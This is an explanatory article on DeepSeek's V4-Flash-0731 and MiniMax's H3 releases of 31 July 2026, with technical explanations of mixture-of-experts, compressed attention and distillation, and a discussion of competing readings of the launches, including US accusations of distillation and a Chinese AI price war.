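# The DeepSeek and MiniMax releases of 31 July 2026

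## What DeepSeek and MiniMax released on 31 July 2026

On Friday 31 July 2026, two Chinese artificial intelligence companies released new models. DeepSeek released the official version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model that responds to text with text, including computer code. MiniMax launched H3, a model that generates short videos with sound. The two products do different jobs and have different competitors, but some of the press treated their releases as a single event. *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (Liu, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, covered both, along with a third model that ByteDance released the same day.

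Without a launch event, DeepSeek announced in its *Change Log* (2026), a running list of updates for software developers, that the official V4-Flash was in public beta on its API, the interface through which other people's programs send requests to a model running on DeepSeek's servers. In *DeepSeek又更新了，这次梁文锋没放大招*, an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, 宋 (2026) took the combination of "official" and "beta" to mean that V4 had not yet reached its final form. The new version, V4-Flash-0731, replaced V4-Flash Preview, which had been available since 24 April. According to DeepSeek, the new version had the same structure and size as the old one and differed only in the last stage of its training, yet scored far higher on tests of multi-step work than the larger V4-Pro Preview.

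The update did not change the V4-Pro API or the models in DeepSeek's app and on its website. Developers could use the updated model through the API, and within hours DeepSeek also published its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Latent Space's *not much happened today* (2026), a newsletter roundup, described the weights as following "almost immediately". The programmer Willison (2026) linked to the 167-gigabyte download in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, a post dated 31 July.

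MiniMax also offered its model, H3, as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but with a longer gap between the two. H3 accepts text, images, video and audio, and produces clips of up to 15 seconds with stereo sound, at 2K resolution (a picture at least 2,000 pixels wide). In its launch post, MiniMax gave the example of generating a clip of a character singing, using the camera movement from one video, the character from a still image and the vocals from an audio file. H3 can also edit existing footage. On 31 July, customers could use it only through MiniMax and partner platforms such as fal and Leonardo. MiniMax said it planned to open the weights "in the coming days, subject to applicable laws and regulations". It published them on 3 August, but only for the part of the system it calls H3-Base.

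V4-Flash-0731 was late. On 29 June DeepSeek announced that the official V4 would arrive in mid-July, as TechNode's *DeepSeek to launch V4 in mid-July with new peak-time API pricing* (2026) reported the next day. Caixin's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash正式版发布 智能体基准测试远超V4-Pro预览版* (2026) pointed out that DeepSeek released only Flash at the end of July, with a promise that V4-Pro would follow soon. The official V4-Pro appeared on 13 August. On 10 September DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, built on a new architecture, and retired V4-Flash-0731 from its API.

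V4-Flash is the smaller of DeepSeek's two V4 models, with less than a fifth of V4-Pro's parameters, so Liu was wrong to call it DeepSeek's "flagship" in any ordinary sense of the word. 宋 more accurately says that Pro is meant to set the upper limit of what DeepSeek's models can do, and Flash to be fast and cheap. Readers who take Flash for the flagship will miss why the claim that it had overtaken the April version of Pro surprised people and drew attention in July.

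### The two companies

DeepSeek is a start-up whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, is a celebrity in the Chinese technology press. It became widely known outside China after it released R1, a model that reasons step by step, in January 2025. It then spent more than a year in what Latent Space calls "comparative obscurity", though it kept updating its models and reached V3.2 in December 2025. On 24 April 2026 it released the V4 Preview in two sizes, Pro and Flash, and published the weights of both. Caixin reported in a headline on 17 July that the company was valued at 350.8 billion yuan after its first funding round, with Tencent, NetEase and the battery maker CATL among the investors.

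Liang's view of where the field is going helps to explain the emphasis of the July update. Dale (2026), in *DeepSeek V4正式版来了，新能力浮出水面，性价比之王开战*, reports that Liang has compared progress towards general artificial intelligence to climbing stairs. The first step was language models, last year's was written-out reasoning, and this year's is agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out long tasks. Liang expects the next step to be continual learning, where a model accumulates experience as a person does and no longer needs to be given the full background each time.

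MiniMax, founded in Shanghai in 2022, is one of a group of well-funded Chinese start-ups known as the "AI tigers". According to Reuters' *China's MiniMax releases H3 video model* (2026), it listed on a stock exchange in January, the second of the group to do so after Z.AI. MiniMax develops two lines of models. The M series consists of language models, and the latest when H3 launched was MiniMax M3, released on 1 June. According to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3*, that model accepts text, images and video but produces only text. The other line generates video. It began with two generations of a model named Hailuo and continues with H3. MiniMax says it wants to bring abilities from the M series into the next H model because, it argues, a system has to understand its source material well before it can generate well from it.

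### Seedance 2.5

The third release of the day came from ByteDance, which owns TikTok and was the biggest competitive threat to MiniMax. Caixin's *字节跳动、MiniMax同日发布新模型 推AI一键完成视频创作* (2026) reports that ByteDance's earlier video model, Seedance 2.0, clearly led the market in the first half of 2026. Seedance 2.0 gained the users OpenAI left behind when it shut down its video model, Sora 2, and China's producers of short serial dramas adopted it quickly because its costs and results were predictable. By the end of June, half of its use came from outside China.

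Seedance 2.5 raised the maximum length of a single clip from 15 seconds to 30, twice H3's limit, and users can extend a clip further over several rounds. Each request can include up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as reference material. ByteDance also promotes the model for uses outside entertainment. Liu lists synthetic footage for training robots, demonstrations of industrial equipment, and simulations of rare road conditions for testing self-driving cars. Early users were enthusiastic, but Latent Space collected reports that the consumer apps produced only 720p video for the time being and that the model did not always follow instructions about music.

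ByteDance was also late, having promised Seedance 2.5 for early July. It released the model on its own platforms, including Jimeng AI and the professional version of its assistant Doubao, and said an API would follow. MiniMax's H3 therefore faced a rival that made longer clips and already had a large audience. In response, MiniMax could offer a lower price than most competitors and the promise of weights that customers could download.

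### The terms needed to follow the debate

A model's *parameters*, also called *weights*, are the numbers it learns in training. Suppose a formula estimates the price of a flat as *a* times its floor area plus *b*. A computer can find the values of *a* and *b* that best fit past sales, which gives a model with two parameters. V4-Flash has 284 billion. Willison gives the figure as 304 billion because the July download includes an extra module to speed up the model's output.

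A *token* is the unit a model processes. In text, it is a word or part of a word. For example, a model might split "unreadable" into "un", "read" and "able". A language model produces its answer one token at a time, each based on everything before it. V4-Flash can take in up to a million tokens at once. In a video model, a token represents a small patch of the picture or a short slice of sound. Developers measure both training data and API use in tokens.

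Running every token through all 284 billion parameters would be slow and expensive, so DeepSeek uses a design called *mixture of experts*. Parts of the model consist of many parallel sub-networks, the "experts", and a small component called a router chooses a few of them for each token. For example, a toy model might have four experts and use two at a time. If the router scores them 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 for a token, it keeps the top two, rescales their scores to 0.625 and 0.375 so that they sum to one, and blends the two outputs in those proportions. The other two experts are not run for that token, but the router may choose them for the next. V4-Flash has 256 routed experts and activates six per token. The division of labour among them emerges in training, without engineers assigning them subjects.

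Such models therefore have two parameter counts. The total determines how much memory a computer needs to hold the model, and the active count largely determines how much calculation each token requires.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash (Preview and 0731) | 24 April and 31 July 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| V4-Pro Preview | 24 April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
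| MiniMax M3 | 1 June 2026 | about 428 billion | about 23 billion | 5.4% |

Training a language model has two main phases. In pretraining, the model practises predicting the next token in a large body of text, which for V4-Flash was more than 32 trillion tokens. This gives the model broad knowledge, but it still tends to continue a question rather than answer it. In *post-training*, the model learns to give useful answers. Developers show it examples of good answers, and then often let it practise. For example, they might ask it to repair a faulty program, have it produce eight attempts, and run automatic checks on each. If three attempts pass, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like those three more likely. The July update to V4-Flash was a new round of post-training on the existing design, or in DeepSeek's words, "only re-post-trained".

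DeepSeek aimed that round mainly at making the model a better *agent*, a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. A language model can only output text on its own, so an agent also needs a *harness*, the software that carries out its requests. If a programmer asks for a bug fix, for example, the harness passes the request to the model along with a list of available tools. The model replies with a command to run the program's tests, and the harness executes it and returns the error message. The model then requests a file, proposes a change and calls for the tests again, until they pass or the harness reaches a limit and stops. 宋 notes that a complicated job can take dozens of calls to the model, sometimes a hundred or more, so any delay or cost in a single call multiplies over the whole task. This is the practical reason to use a small, fast model for agents.

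The same model can do better in one harness than in another, which complicates comparisons of agents. DeepSeek ran its published coding tests in its own DeepSeek Harness, which it had not yet released on 31 July. Dale traces the harness to a team that DeepSeek formed in March under Cui Tianyi, who had spent nine years at the trading firm Jane Street. DeepSeek also adapted V4-Flash to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so that programmers could keep using Codex with DeepSeek's model.

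*Open weights* are parameters that a developer publishes for download, under a licence that may or may not restrict their use. With API access, by contrast, the developer can change which model users get. A program that requested "deepseek-v4-flash" from DeepSeek's servers got the Preview on 30 July and V4-Flash-0731 soon afterwards, with no change to its code. Since 10 September DeepSeek has temporarily directed the same name to V4.1-Flash. Anyone who downloaded the July weights still has the July model, can alter it, and can run it without sending data to DeepSeek, but has to supply the hardware. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions a compressed version that needs a machine with 110 gigabytes of memory, several times what an ordinary laptop has. Open weights also do not show how a company made its model, and DeepSeek did not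 disclose the training data for V4-Flash.

The last term, *distillation*, is the most contentious. It means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest version, a developer trains a weaker model to reproduce a strong model's solutions to, say, ten thousand mathematics problems. DeepSeek uses a variant called on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answer and the training procedure corrects it, piece by piece, towards what the teacher would have written. If the student's answer has reached "the capital of Australia is" and the student gives "Sydney" a probability of 60 per cent but the teacher gives it 2 per cent, training lowers the student's probability. This corrects the mistakes the student makes, which the teacher's finished solutions might never cover. For V4-Flash Preview, the teachers were more than ten specialist models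 that DeepSeek had itself trained in fields such as mathematics and coding. These are complete models, unrelated to the "experts" inside a mixture of experts.

Companies routinely distill their own models, but some American officials suspect Chinese developers of distilling competitors' models without permission. Liu reports that in the days before the releases, senior US officials said they would investigate Chinese companies for distilling leading American models and might impose sanctions. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the American moves had no basis in fact or law.

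## Three interpretations of the releases

Observers interpreted the DeepSeek, MiniMax and ByteDance releases in light of arguments that were already under way. The Ministry of Commerce had replied to Washington four days earlier, and Chinese developers had been cutting prices since June. Chinese state media credited domestic research, US officials had just accused Chinese developers of copying American models, and business reporters in China saw companies competing for customers.

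### Home-grown breakthroughs

Liu makes the case for Chinese innovation in Global Times, a state-run newspaper, mainly through an interview with Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University's Maritime Silk Road Institute. Hu said it was "no coincidence" that the releases came together. In Hu's account, years of work had given Chinese models advantages in performance, openness and cost, and the results were now arriving in a burst.

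Hu also explained why this should happen in China. The country has a huge market for applications, a broad industrial base where companies can try out models in many settings, and a government programme, "AI+", that makes it easier for industries to adopt them. Hu thinks that competition between countries in AI depends less on any single technology than on the ecosystem of developers, tools and products that grows up around a model. Hu therefore thinks American restrictions will backfire. A country that builds "small yards with high walls" around key technologies may benefit for a while, but Hu expects it to end up outside the ecosystem that everyone else uses.

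*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) supports part of this argument, although it was written for a US congressional commission that studies the economic and security risks of trade with China. It describes a feedback loop. Most Chinese developers publish their weights and charge far less than foreign competitors, so more people adopt their models. Adoption leads to further development, which attracts more users. By March, developers had built more than 100,000 derivative models on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models.

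*天下苦闭源模型久矣，MiniMax要做多模态领域的Deepseek*, an article on the Chinese business site TMTPost, applies similar reasoning to H3 and casts MiniMax as the DeepSeek of video. Before H3, the leading video models were all closed. A film studio will not upload footage from an unreleased series to someone else's servers, and a game company is just as protective of its characters. Such customers can run a strong open model on their own machines, an option closed competitors do not offer. The article attributes H3's low price to engineering, particularly a method of compressing video that leaves the model fewer tokens to process.

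Liu adds two figures from CCTV News, part of China's state broadcaster. One is that Chinese open models "now account for 41 percent of global downloads". The number comes from Hugging Face's March report (2026) on downloads from its own website. It covers February 2025 to February 2026, when the American share was 36.5 per cent, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*. That period ended before DeepSeek released even the V4 Preview, so the 41 per cent includes no downloads of V4-Flash or H3.

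Download counts are also a poor measure of use. A company that downloads V4-Flash once and serves it to ten thousand customers adds one download, while an automated test that fetches a tiny model every night adds 365 a year. Hugging Face acknowledges that automated systems inflate the numbers for small models, and puts the median size of a downloaded model in 2025 at 406 million parameters. V4-Flash is about 700 times larger. Much of China's total also comes from one company, Alibaba. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) gives Qwen about 2.045 billion downloads from Hugging Face in 2026, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. But these counts leave out ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models, so they probably understate China's total.

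Other counts based on Hugging Face data give quite different shares. CGTN's *China overtakes U.S. in global open-source AI model market* (2025) reports a count by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face, and The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports another that covers only popular new models.

| Count | China | United States | China's share relative to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
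| All downloads, February 2025 to February 2026 (Hugging Face, daily.dev) | 41% | 36.5% | 1.12 times |
| All downloads, year to late 2025 (CGTN) | 17.1% | 15.8% | 1.08 times |
| Popular new models, 2025 (The Decoder) | 44.2% | 27.9% | 1.58 times |

Each country's share of downloads depends on how researchers treat models with no clear nationality. Models from individuals and scattered groups account for about half of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, and including them in the total lowers every country's share. China leads in all three counts, so its lead is more certain than the figure of 41 per cent.

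The other figure concerns OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach many companies' models through one API. According to CCTV, its five most-used models in July were all Chinese: Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, DeepSeek's V4-Flash, Tencent's HY3, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. This ranking measures use, but only through OpenRouter. It excludes a bank that buys access directly from Anthropic, for example, and anyone chatting with ChatGPT. OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing a line of code, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most. The ranking also reflects volume, so a cheap model can top it while earning little. V4-Flash's use in July was almost entirely of the Preview, since V4-Flash-0731 came out on the last day of the month.

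### Borrowed capability

The American accusations of July began after Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 in the middle of the month. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that came close to the best American models at coding. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the government would examine China's leading open-weight models for stolen technology. He expected this to happen within days or weeks. Asia Times quotes him as saying that "watermarks" of American models were turning up on many Chinese ones, apparently meaning traces in their output that suggest they were trained on American models' responses.

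US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told CNBC the same day that the administration was taking "a very close look" at how China spreads its AI, as PYMNTS's *US Threatens Sanctions on China Over Alleged AI Model Theft* reports. A day later, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the most specific charge, writing that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's model Fable to develop K3. He wrote that Moonshot used an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Moonshot denied the charge, and CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* notes that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew.

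None of these officials objected to distillation itself. Kratsios called it vital for making smaller, more efficient models, and condemned only large-scale, covert distillation aimed at stealing American technology. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests that this distinction would let the government act against particular Chinese companies without restricting open models in general, which many American businesses use.

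Bessent proposed financial sanctions and a place on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need special permission to obtain American technology. A listing could cut Moonshot off from American chips, software and cloud services, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026). In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a panel of government agencies had approved listing DeepSeek, but that the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a bill in the House of Representatives that would go further and require a public list of companies that copy American models.

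In July Kratsios accused only Moonshot by name, but the suspicion extends to DeepSeek and MiniMax, the makers of V4-Flash and H3, because of earlier accusations. In February Anthropic accused all three companies of distilling its Claude models, and in April a State Department cable named the same three, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

If the distillation charge is right, it explains both the high scores and the low prices. Kratsios warned in an April memo, summarised by ASIS International, that foreign companies could use distillation to release products that appear to match American ones on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. A developer that trains on a competitor's answers to hard coding problems skips much of the expensive research behind them, so it can charge less for a model that does well on similar problems.

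In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) develops this into an argument about trade. Fedasiuk argues that American companies spend billions to advance the technology, while Chinese companies extract the results through fake accounts and give them away, undercutting the companies that paid for the work. Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, compares this to China's subsidised expansion in steel, solar panels and shipbuilding, and wants sanctions on companies that commit fraud to obtain the data. But Fedasiuk concedes that Chinese companies do serious engineering of their own, and that stopping the fraud would "slow, not stop" them. The essay also claims that Chinese models handle most of the world's AI workloads, which neither download counts nor OpenRouter's ranking can establish.

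The pressure on Chinese developers increased in the autumn. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported in November that the Commerce Department had introduced a new rule and that American AI companies were also clamping down. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad.

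### Routine updates in a price war

The Chinese business press often described DeepSeek's new round of post-training as ordinary maintenance for a company whose customers can leave at any time. Hugging Face found that interest in an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, so developers lose ground unless they update often. V4-Flash Preview was 14 weeks old when DeepSeek replaced it.

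MiniMax made price central to its launch. It charged 0.8 yuan per second of 2K video, or 12 yuan for a clip of the maximum length, and said this was less than a third of what mainstream models cost at that resolution. In the National Business Daily article *大模型“价格战”烧向多模态*, 陈 (2026) asks whether the price war among language models has now reached models that handle pictures and sound. In June, MiniMax had already undercut competitors with its language model M3, and ByteDance had released a reduced version of Seedance 2.0 that cost about half as much to run as the original.

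The bleakest version of this view appears in TMTPost's *MiniMax，拼命游过斩杀线*. The title describes MiniMax swimming for its life past the "kill line", a video-game term for the level of health below which one blow kills a character. The article argues that two events in July created such a line for the industry. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, so any new model had to compete with a very strong one that was free to download. DeepSeek also cut V4-Flash's price for repeated input, which is text its servers have recently processed, to 0.02 yuan per million tokens. V4-Flash's output cost about a ninetieth as much per token as that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

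TMTPost places MiniMax among the developers that can match neither Moonshot's performance nor DeepSeek's prices and so have little chance of surviving. H3 ranked first for video editing on one leaderboard, but TMTPost judges that it was not the best overall in either quality or price. It therefore sees the promise to publish H3's weights mainly as a reaction to competitors' actions. MiniMax lacked ByteDance's platforms and users, and hoped that outside developers and chipmakers would make up for this. It was also spending more than three times its revenue on research.

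Tian Feng, head of a Chinese research institute, told 陈 that H3's price came from lower costs rather than selling at a loss. Tian nevertheless called the price cuts a "clearing operation", in which leading companies raise the bar until weaker ones leave the market. Tian expects the industry to end up shaped like a dumbbell, with a few developers of large general models at one end, many small companies building applications at the other, and little in between.

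### Where the interpretations part

These accounts are partly compatible. A company can make a real advance and price it low to survive, and it can do original research while also training on a competitor's outputs. Four questions help show how much of each account is true.

Outside testers can check whether the reported gains hold up on tasks and in harnesses that DeepSeek did not choose. If they find that V4-Flash-0731 is far better than the Preview, Hu's claim about performance becomes more credible. Gains only on well-known benchmarks would fit Kratsios's warning about copied models, although a copied model can also be good. A real but moderate improvement would suggest a routine update.

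Hu's ecosystem can grow only if outsiders can use, alter and build on what the companies publish. If MiniMax or DeepSeek withholds important parts or restricts commercial use, the published weights look more like advertising for a paid service, which favours the price-war interpretation. Openness is not evidence for or against copying, but it makes copying more serious to American officials, because nobody can recall weights once others have downloaded them.

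All three interpretations can explain the low prices, so telling them apart depends on whether the prices can last, and why. If prices stay low because the models are cheap to run, that would support Hu's view and Tian's account of H3. If the companies are selling at a loss and have to raise prices once investors lose patience, the price-war interpretation is right. If the savings come from copying American models, they would last only until Chinese developers lose access to those models or the government penalises them for copying.

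The remaining question is where the capability came from. Proof that DeepSeek or MiniMax trained these models on large volumes of covertly obtained American outputs would favour the officials' view, while evidence that the improvement came from the companies' own methods and data would favour Hu's. If it came mostly from techniques the whole industry already shares, "routine update" would be the better description. The evidence has to concern V4-Flash and H3, because how Moonshot built Kimi K3 does not show how DeepSeek and MiniMax trained their models.

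## How DeepSeek-V4-Flash works and what the July update changed

DeepSeek described the design of V4-Flash in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report on the Preview models. Like most language models, V4-Flash is a *transformer*, a stack of layers that update in turn the list of numbers representing each token. It has 43 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer begins with *attention*, which brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the numbers for "it" can reflect the noun that "it" refers to. The mixture of experts then processes each token separately.

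Nearly all of the model's 284 billion parameters are in the experts. Each expert consists of three tables of 4,096 by 2,048 numbers, or about 25 million parameters. Each of the 43 layers has 256 routed experts, which together hold about 277 billion parameters across the model. In each layer, every token passes through six experts chosen by the router and one "shared" expert that all tokens use.

DeepSeek pretrained the model on 32 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and other long documents. It began with passages of about 4,000 tokens and lengthened them to 16,000, 64,000 and finally one million. An ordinary transformer passes results between layers by adding each layer's output to a single running list of numbers per token. V4-Flash keeps four such lists and mixes them between layers, under a constraint that stops the numbers from growing out of control across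 many layers. The design choice that matters most for agents and for DeepSeek's prices is how V4-Flash handles long texts.

### Why long texts are expensive

In attention, each token gets a *query*, a *key* and a *value*, which are all vectors (lists of numbers). To process a token, the model compares that token's query with the key of every earlier token to give each earlier token a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If three earlier tokens score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model then multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds the results.

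The number of comparisons in attention grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs of tokens, and a text of one million tokens has about 500 billion, a million times as many.

Memory is the other problem. A language model writes one token at a time, and the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the server stores them in a *KV cache* instead of recomputing them at every step. As a baseline, DeepSeek uses a common configuration with eight keys and eight values per token in each layer. Each key or value is 128 two-byte numbers, which makes 4,096 bytes per token per layer. In a model with 43 layers, a single conversation of one million tokens would need about 176 gigabytes, slightly more than the whole V4-Flash download.

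Agents run into these problems quickly because every file they open and every error message they receive adds to the text. V4-Flash also keeps all its earlier reasoning in the text while it uses tools. Its predecessor, V3.2, discarded that reasoning whenever the user sent a new message and then had to work out again how far it had got.

### Compressed Sparse Attention

DeepSeek's first remedy, Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA), stores fewer entries and reads only a small selection of them. It starts by computing vectors of 512 numbers that serve as key and value at once. It then merges the vectors of every *m* tokens into one entry. In V4-Flash, *m* is 4. The merged entry is a weighted sum:

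C\*(i) = Σ Sᵃ(j) ⊙ Cᵃ(j) + Σ Sᵇ(j) ⊙ Cᵇ(j)

Here *i* is the number of the block and *j* the number of a token. The first sum runs over the *m* tokens in block *i*, and the second over the *m* tokens in the block before it. Cᵃ(j) and Cᵇ(j) are two versions of token *j*'s vector, which the model gets by multiplying the token's 4,096 numbers by two learned tables. Sᵃ(j) and Sᵇ(j) are the weights, and ⊙ means multiplying two vectors number by number, so each of the 512 numbers has a weight of its own. The weights come from a softmax over all 2*m* tokens involved:

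S(j) = exp(Z(j) + B(j)) / Σ exp(Z + B)

Z(j) is a raw importance score that the model computes from token *j* with another learned table, and B(j) is a learned adjustment for the token's position in its block. Both have *a* and *b* versions, like the vectors. The sum in the denominator covers the 2*m* tokens.

If we ignore the overlap with the previous block, each of the 512 numbers in a merged entry is a weighted sum of the numbers in the same place for the block's four tokens. For example, if those numbers are 2, 4, 0 and 6, and the weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1, the merged number is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0.6 = 2.6. In another place the fourth token might have most of the weight, so the entry can preserve different things from different tokens. With the overlap, each token contributes to two entries, but there is still only one entry for every four tokens.

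Next, a small component called the indexer estimates which entries are relevant to the token that the model is processing. Its score for token *t* and block *s* is:

I(t,s) = Σₕ w(t,h) · ReLU(q(t,h) · K(s))

The sum runs over the indexer's 64 heads, which compute scores in parallel, and *h* identifies the head. The query q(t,h) is a vector of 128 numbers that head *h* derives from token *t*. K(s) is the indexer's own key for block *s*, also 128 numbers long and merged in the same way as the main entries. The dot between them means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the products. ReLU turns a negative sum into zero, and w(t,h) is head *h*'s weight for token *t*.

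Suppose an indexer has only two heads, weighted 0.5 and 0.8. If the comparisons for one block give 3 and −2, the negative result counts as zero and the block's score is 0.5 × 3 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.5. If another block gets 1 and 2, its score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.1, so the indexer ranks it higher.

The model keeps the *k* entries with the highest scores, 512 in V4-Flash, and applies ordinary attention only to those and to the last 128 tokens in uncompressed form. The uncompressed tokens are included because a token cannot use the merged entry for its own block, which would contain information from later tokens, and because the most recent words usually matter most.

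### Heavily Compressed Attention

The second remedy, Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA), merges far more tokens into each entry. The number per entry, *m′*, is 128. The formula is simpler because the blocks do not overlap:

C\*(i) = Σ S(j) ⊙ C(j)

The sum runs over the 128 tokens in block *i*, and the weights S(j) come from a softmax over those tokens. HCA leaves so few entries that it needs no indexer. Each new token attends to all of them and, as in CSA, to the last 128 tokens in uncompressed form. HCA therefore covers the entire text coarsely, while CSA covers selected places in more detail. The first two layers of V4-Flash attend only to the last 128 tokens, and the other 41 alternate between the two methods.

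### What the two methods save

For a new token at the end of a text of one million tokens, the numbers in each type of layer are:

| | Ordinary attention | CSA | HCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per stored entry | 1 | 4 | 128 |
| Entries for the whole text | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 7,812 |
| Entries the new token attends to | 1,000,000 | 512 | 7,812 |
| Recent tokens added uncompressed | none needed | 128 | 128 |

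In HCA, the last 64 tokens are too few to fill a block, but the uncompressed window covers them. In CSA, the 512 entries correspond to about 2,000 tokens, or 0.2 per cent of the text.

The indexer in CSA still has to score all 250,000 entries. With 64 heads and 128 numbers per comparison, that takes about 2 billion multiplications per layer. This is far more than the roughly 42 million needed for attention to the 640 selected and recent entries, but far less than the roughly 66 billion that ordinary attention would need with vectors of the same size. DeepSeek speeds up the search further by using four-bit numbers, which can each take only 16 values. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's report on the model that replaced V4-Flash in September, still describes the repeated scoring as a major bottleneck at extreme lengths. In the newer model, 30 of the 40 layers reuse an earlier layer's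 selection instead of searching, four search a shortlist of at most 16,384 positions, and HCA has been removed.

DeepSeek estimates that with a context of one million tokens, V4-Flash needs 10 per cent of the computation V3.2 needs for each new token, and 7 per cent of the cache. Some of the saving in computation comes from activating fewer parameters per token, 13 billion compared with V3.2's 37 billion, rather than from changes to attention. V4-Pro Preview is a better test of the attention design because it activates 49 billion parameters, more than V3.2, but still needs only 27 per cent of V3.2's computation and 10 per cent of its cache.

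DeepSeek later reported that V4.1-Flash stores 890 bytes per token in its main cache, about a quarter of what V4-Flash stores. One million tokens would therefore take about 3.6 gigabytes in V4-Flash, compared with 176 gigabytes in the ordinary configuration. DeepSeek also keeps the compressed entries on disk. When a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, DeepSeek's servers can load those entries and skip most of the work, which is why the company can charge so little for repeated input.

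A model's answers do not reveal how its attention works, so DeepSeek could not have learned this design by training on a rival's answers. The architecture is the clearest evidence for Hu Qimu's claim that Chinese companies do substantial research of their own, wherever their training data came from.

Compression does lose information. In *Periodic Weak Spots* (2026), Zhu, Yi and colleagues at ByteDance's research group Seed describe an odd consequence. They asked the base version of V4-Flash, the model before post-training, to complete a line of DeepSeek's own code that broke off after "FP". The correct continuation was "8". When they added a decorative comment above the code and varied only its length, the model's preferred answer switched between "8" and "32" in a pattern that repeated every four tokens, which is also the interval at which CSA starts a new block.

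Zhu and colleagues also hid about 16,000 pairs of items in a text of 128,000 tokens and asked V4 models for the partner of one item. Accuracy differed by up to 40 percentage points depending on where in its four-token block the item fell. Post-training reduced the differences, but they remained large. V4-Flash-0731 also switched answers periodically in the code test. To check whether compression was the cause, the researchers trained small models from scratch with and without it. All the compressed models showed the pattern, and the others showed nothing comparable. ByteDance competes with DeepSeek, but anyone can repeat the tests on the published weights. Adding a few characters to the start of a prompt can therefore affect whether the model finds a fact further down.

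### From specialists to a single model

DeepSeek post-trained V4-Flash Preview in two stages. In the first, it turned copies of the pretrained model into separate specialists for fields such as mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions. Each specialist learned first from examples of good answers in its field (*supervised fine-tuning*) and then from rewards for its own successful attempts (*reinforcement learning*).

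For the practice, DeepSeek used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each receives a reward. What counts is how far an answer's reward lies above or below the group's average. In the simplest version:

A(i) = r(i) − r̄

Here r(i) is the reward for answer *i*, r̄ is the average reward in the group, and A(i) is the "advantage" of the answer. In the earlier example, three of eight attempts to repair a program pass the tests. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average is 0.375. Training makes the three successful attempts more likely, in proportion to their advantage of 0.625, and the five failures less likely, in proportion to their advantage of −0.375. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so developers need many problems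 that are neither too easy nor too hard.

Automatic tests can provide the reward for code and for mathematics with a definite answer. For tasks such as writing, the model grades answers against a list of criteria, and DeepSeek trains its grading and answering together. DeepSeek says this takes few human judgements. It also trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning by varying the penalty for long answers. For agent tasks, it built a system of isolated virtual computers on which models can run commands without damaging anything else. One cluster runs hundreds of thousands of these computers at a time.

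In the second stage, DeepSeek merged the specialists into one model by on-policy distillation, with the specialists as teachers. The training procedure minimises this loss, a number that measures how far the student is from its teachers:

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · D(π_θ ‖ πᵢ)

The symbol θ stands for the student's parameters, and π_θ for the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. The probabilities of teacher *i* are πᵢ, and wᵢ is the weight that DeepSeek gives to that teacher. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. At each point in the student's answer it is:

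D(π_θ ‖ πᵢ) = Σᵥ π_θ(v) · log(π_θ(v) / πᵢ(v))

This sum runs over every token *v* in the model's vocabulary of about 128,000. It is zero when the student and teacher match exactly and grows as they diverge.

In the earlier example, "the capital of Australia is", the student gives "Sydney" a probability of 60 per cent and the teacher gives it 2 per cent. If "Canberra" gets all the remaining probability in both cases, the divergence is 0.6 × log(0.6 / 0.02) + 0.4 × log(0.4 / 0.98), or about 1.68, using natural logarithms. Once training has lowered the student's probability for "Sydney" to 10 per cent, the divergence is about 0.08.

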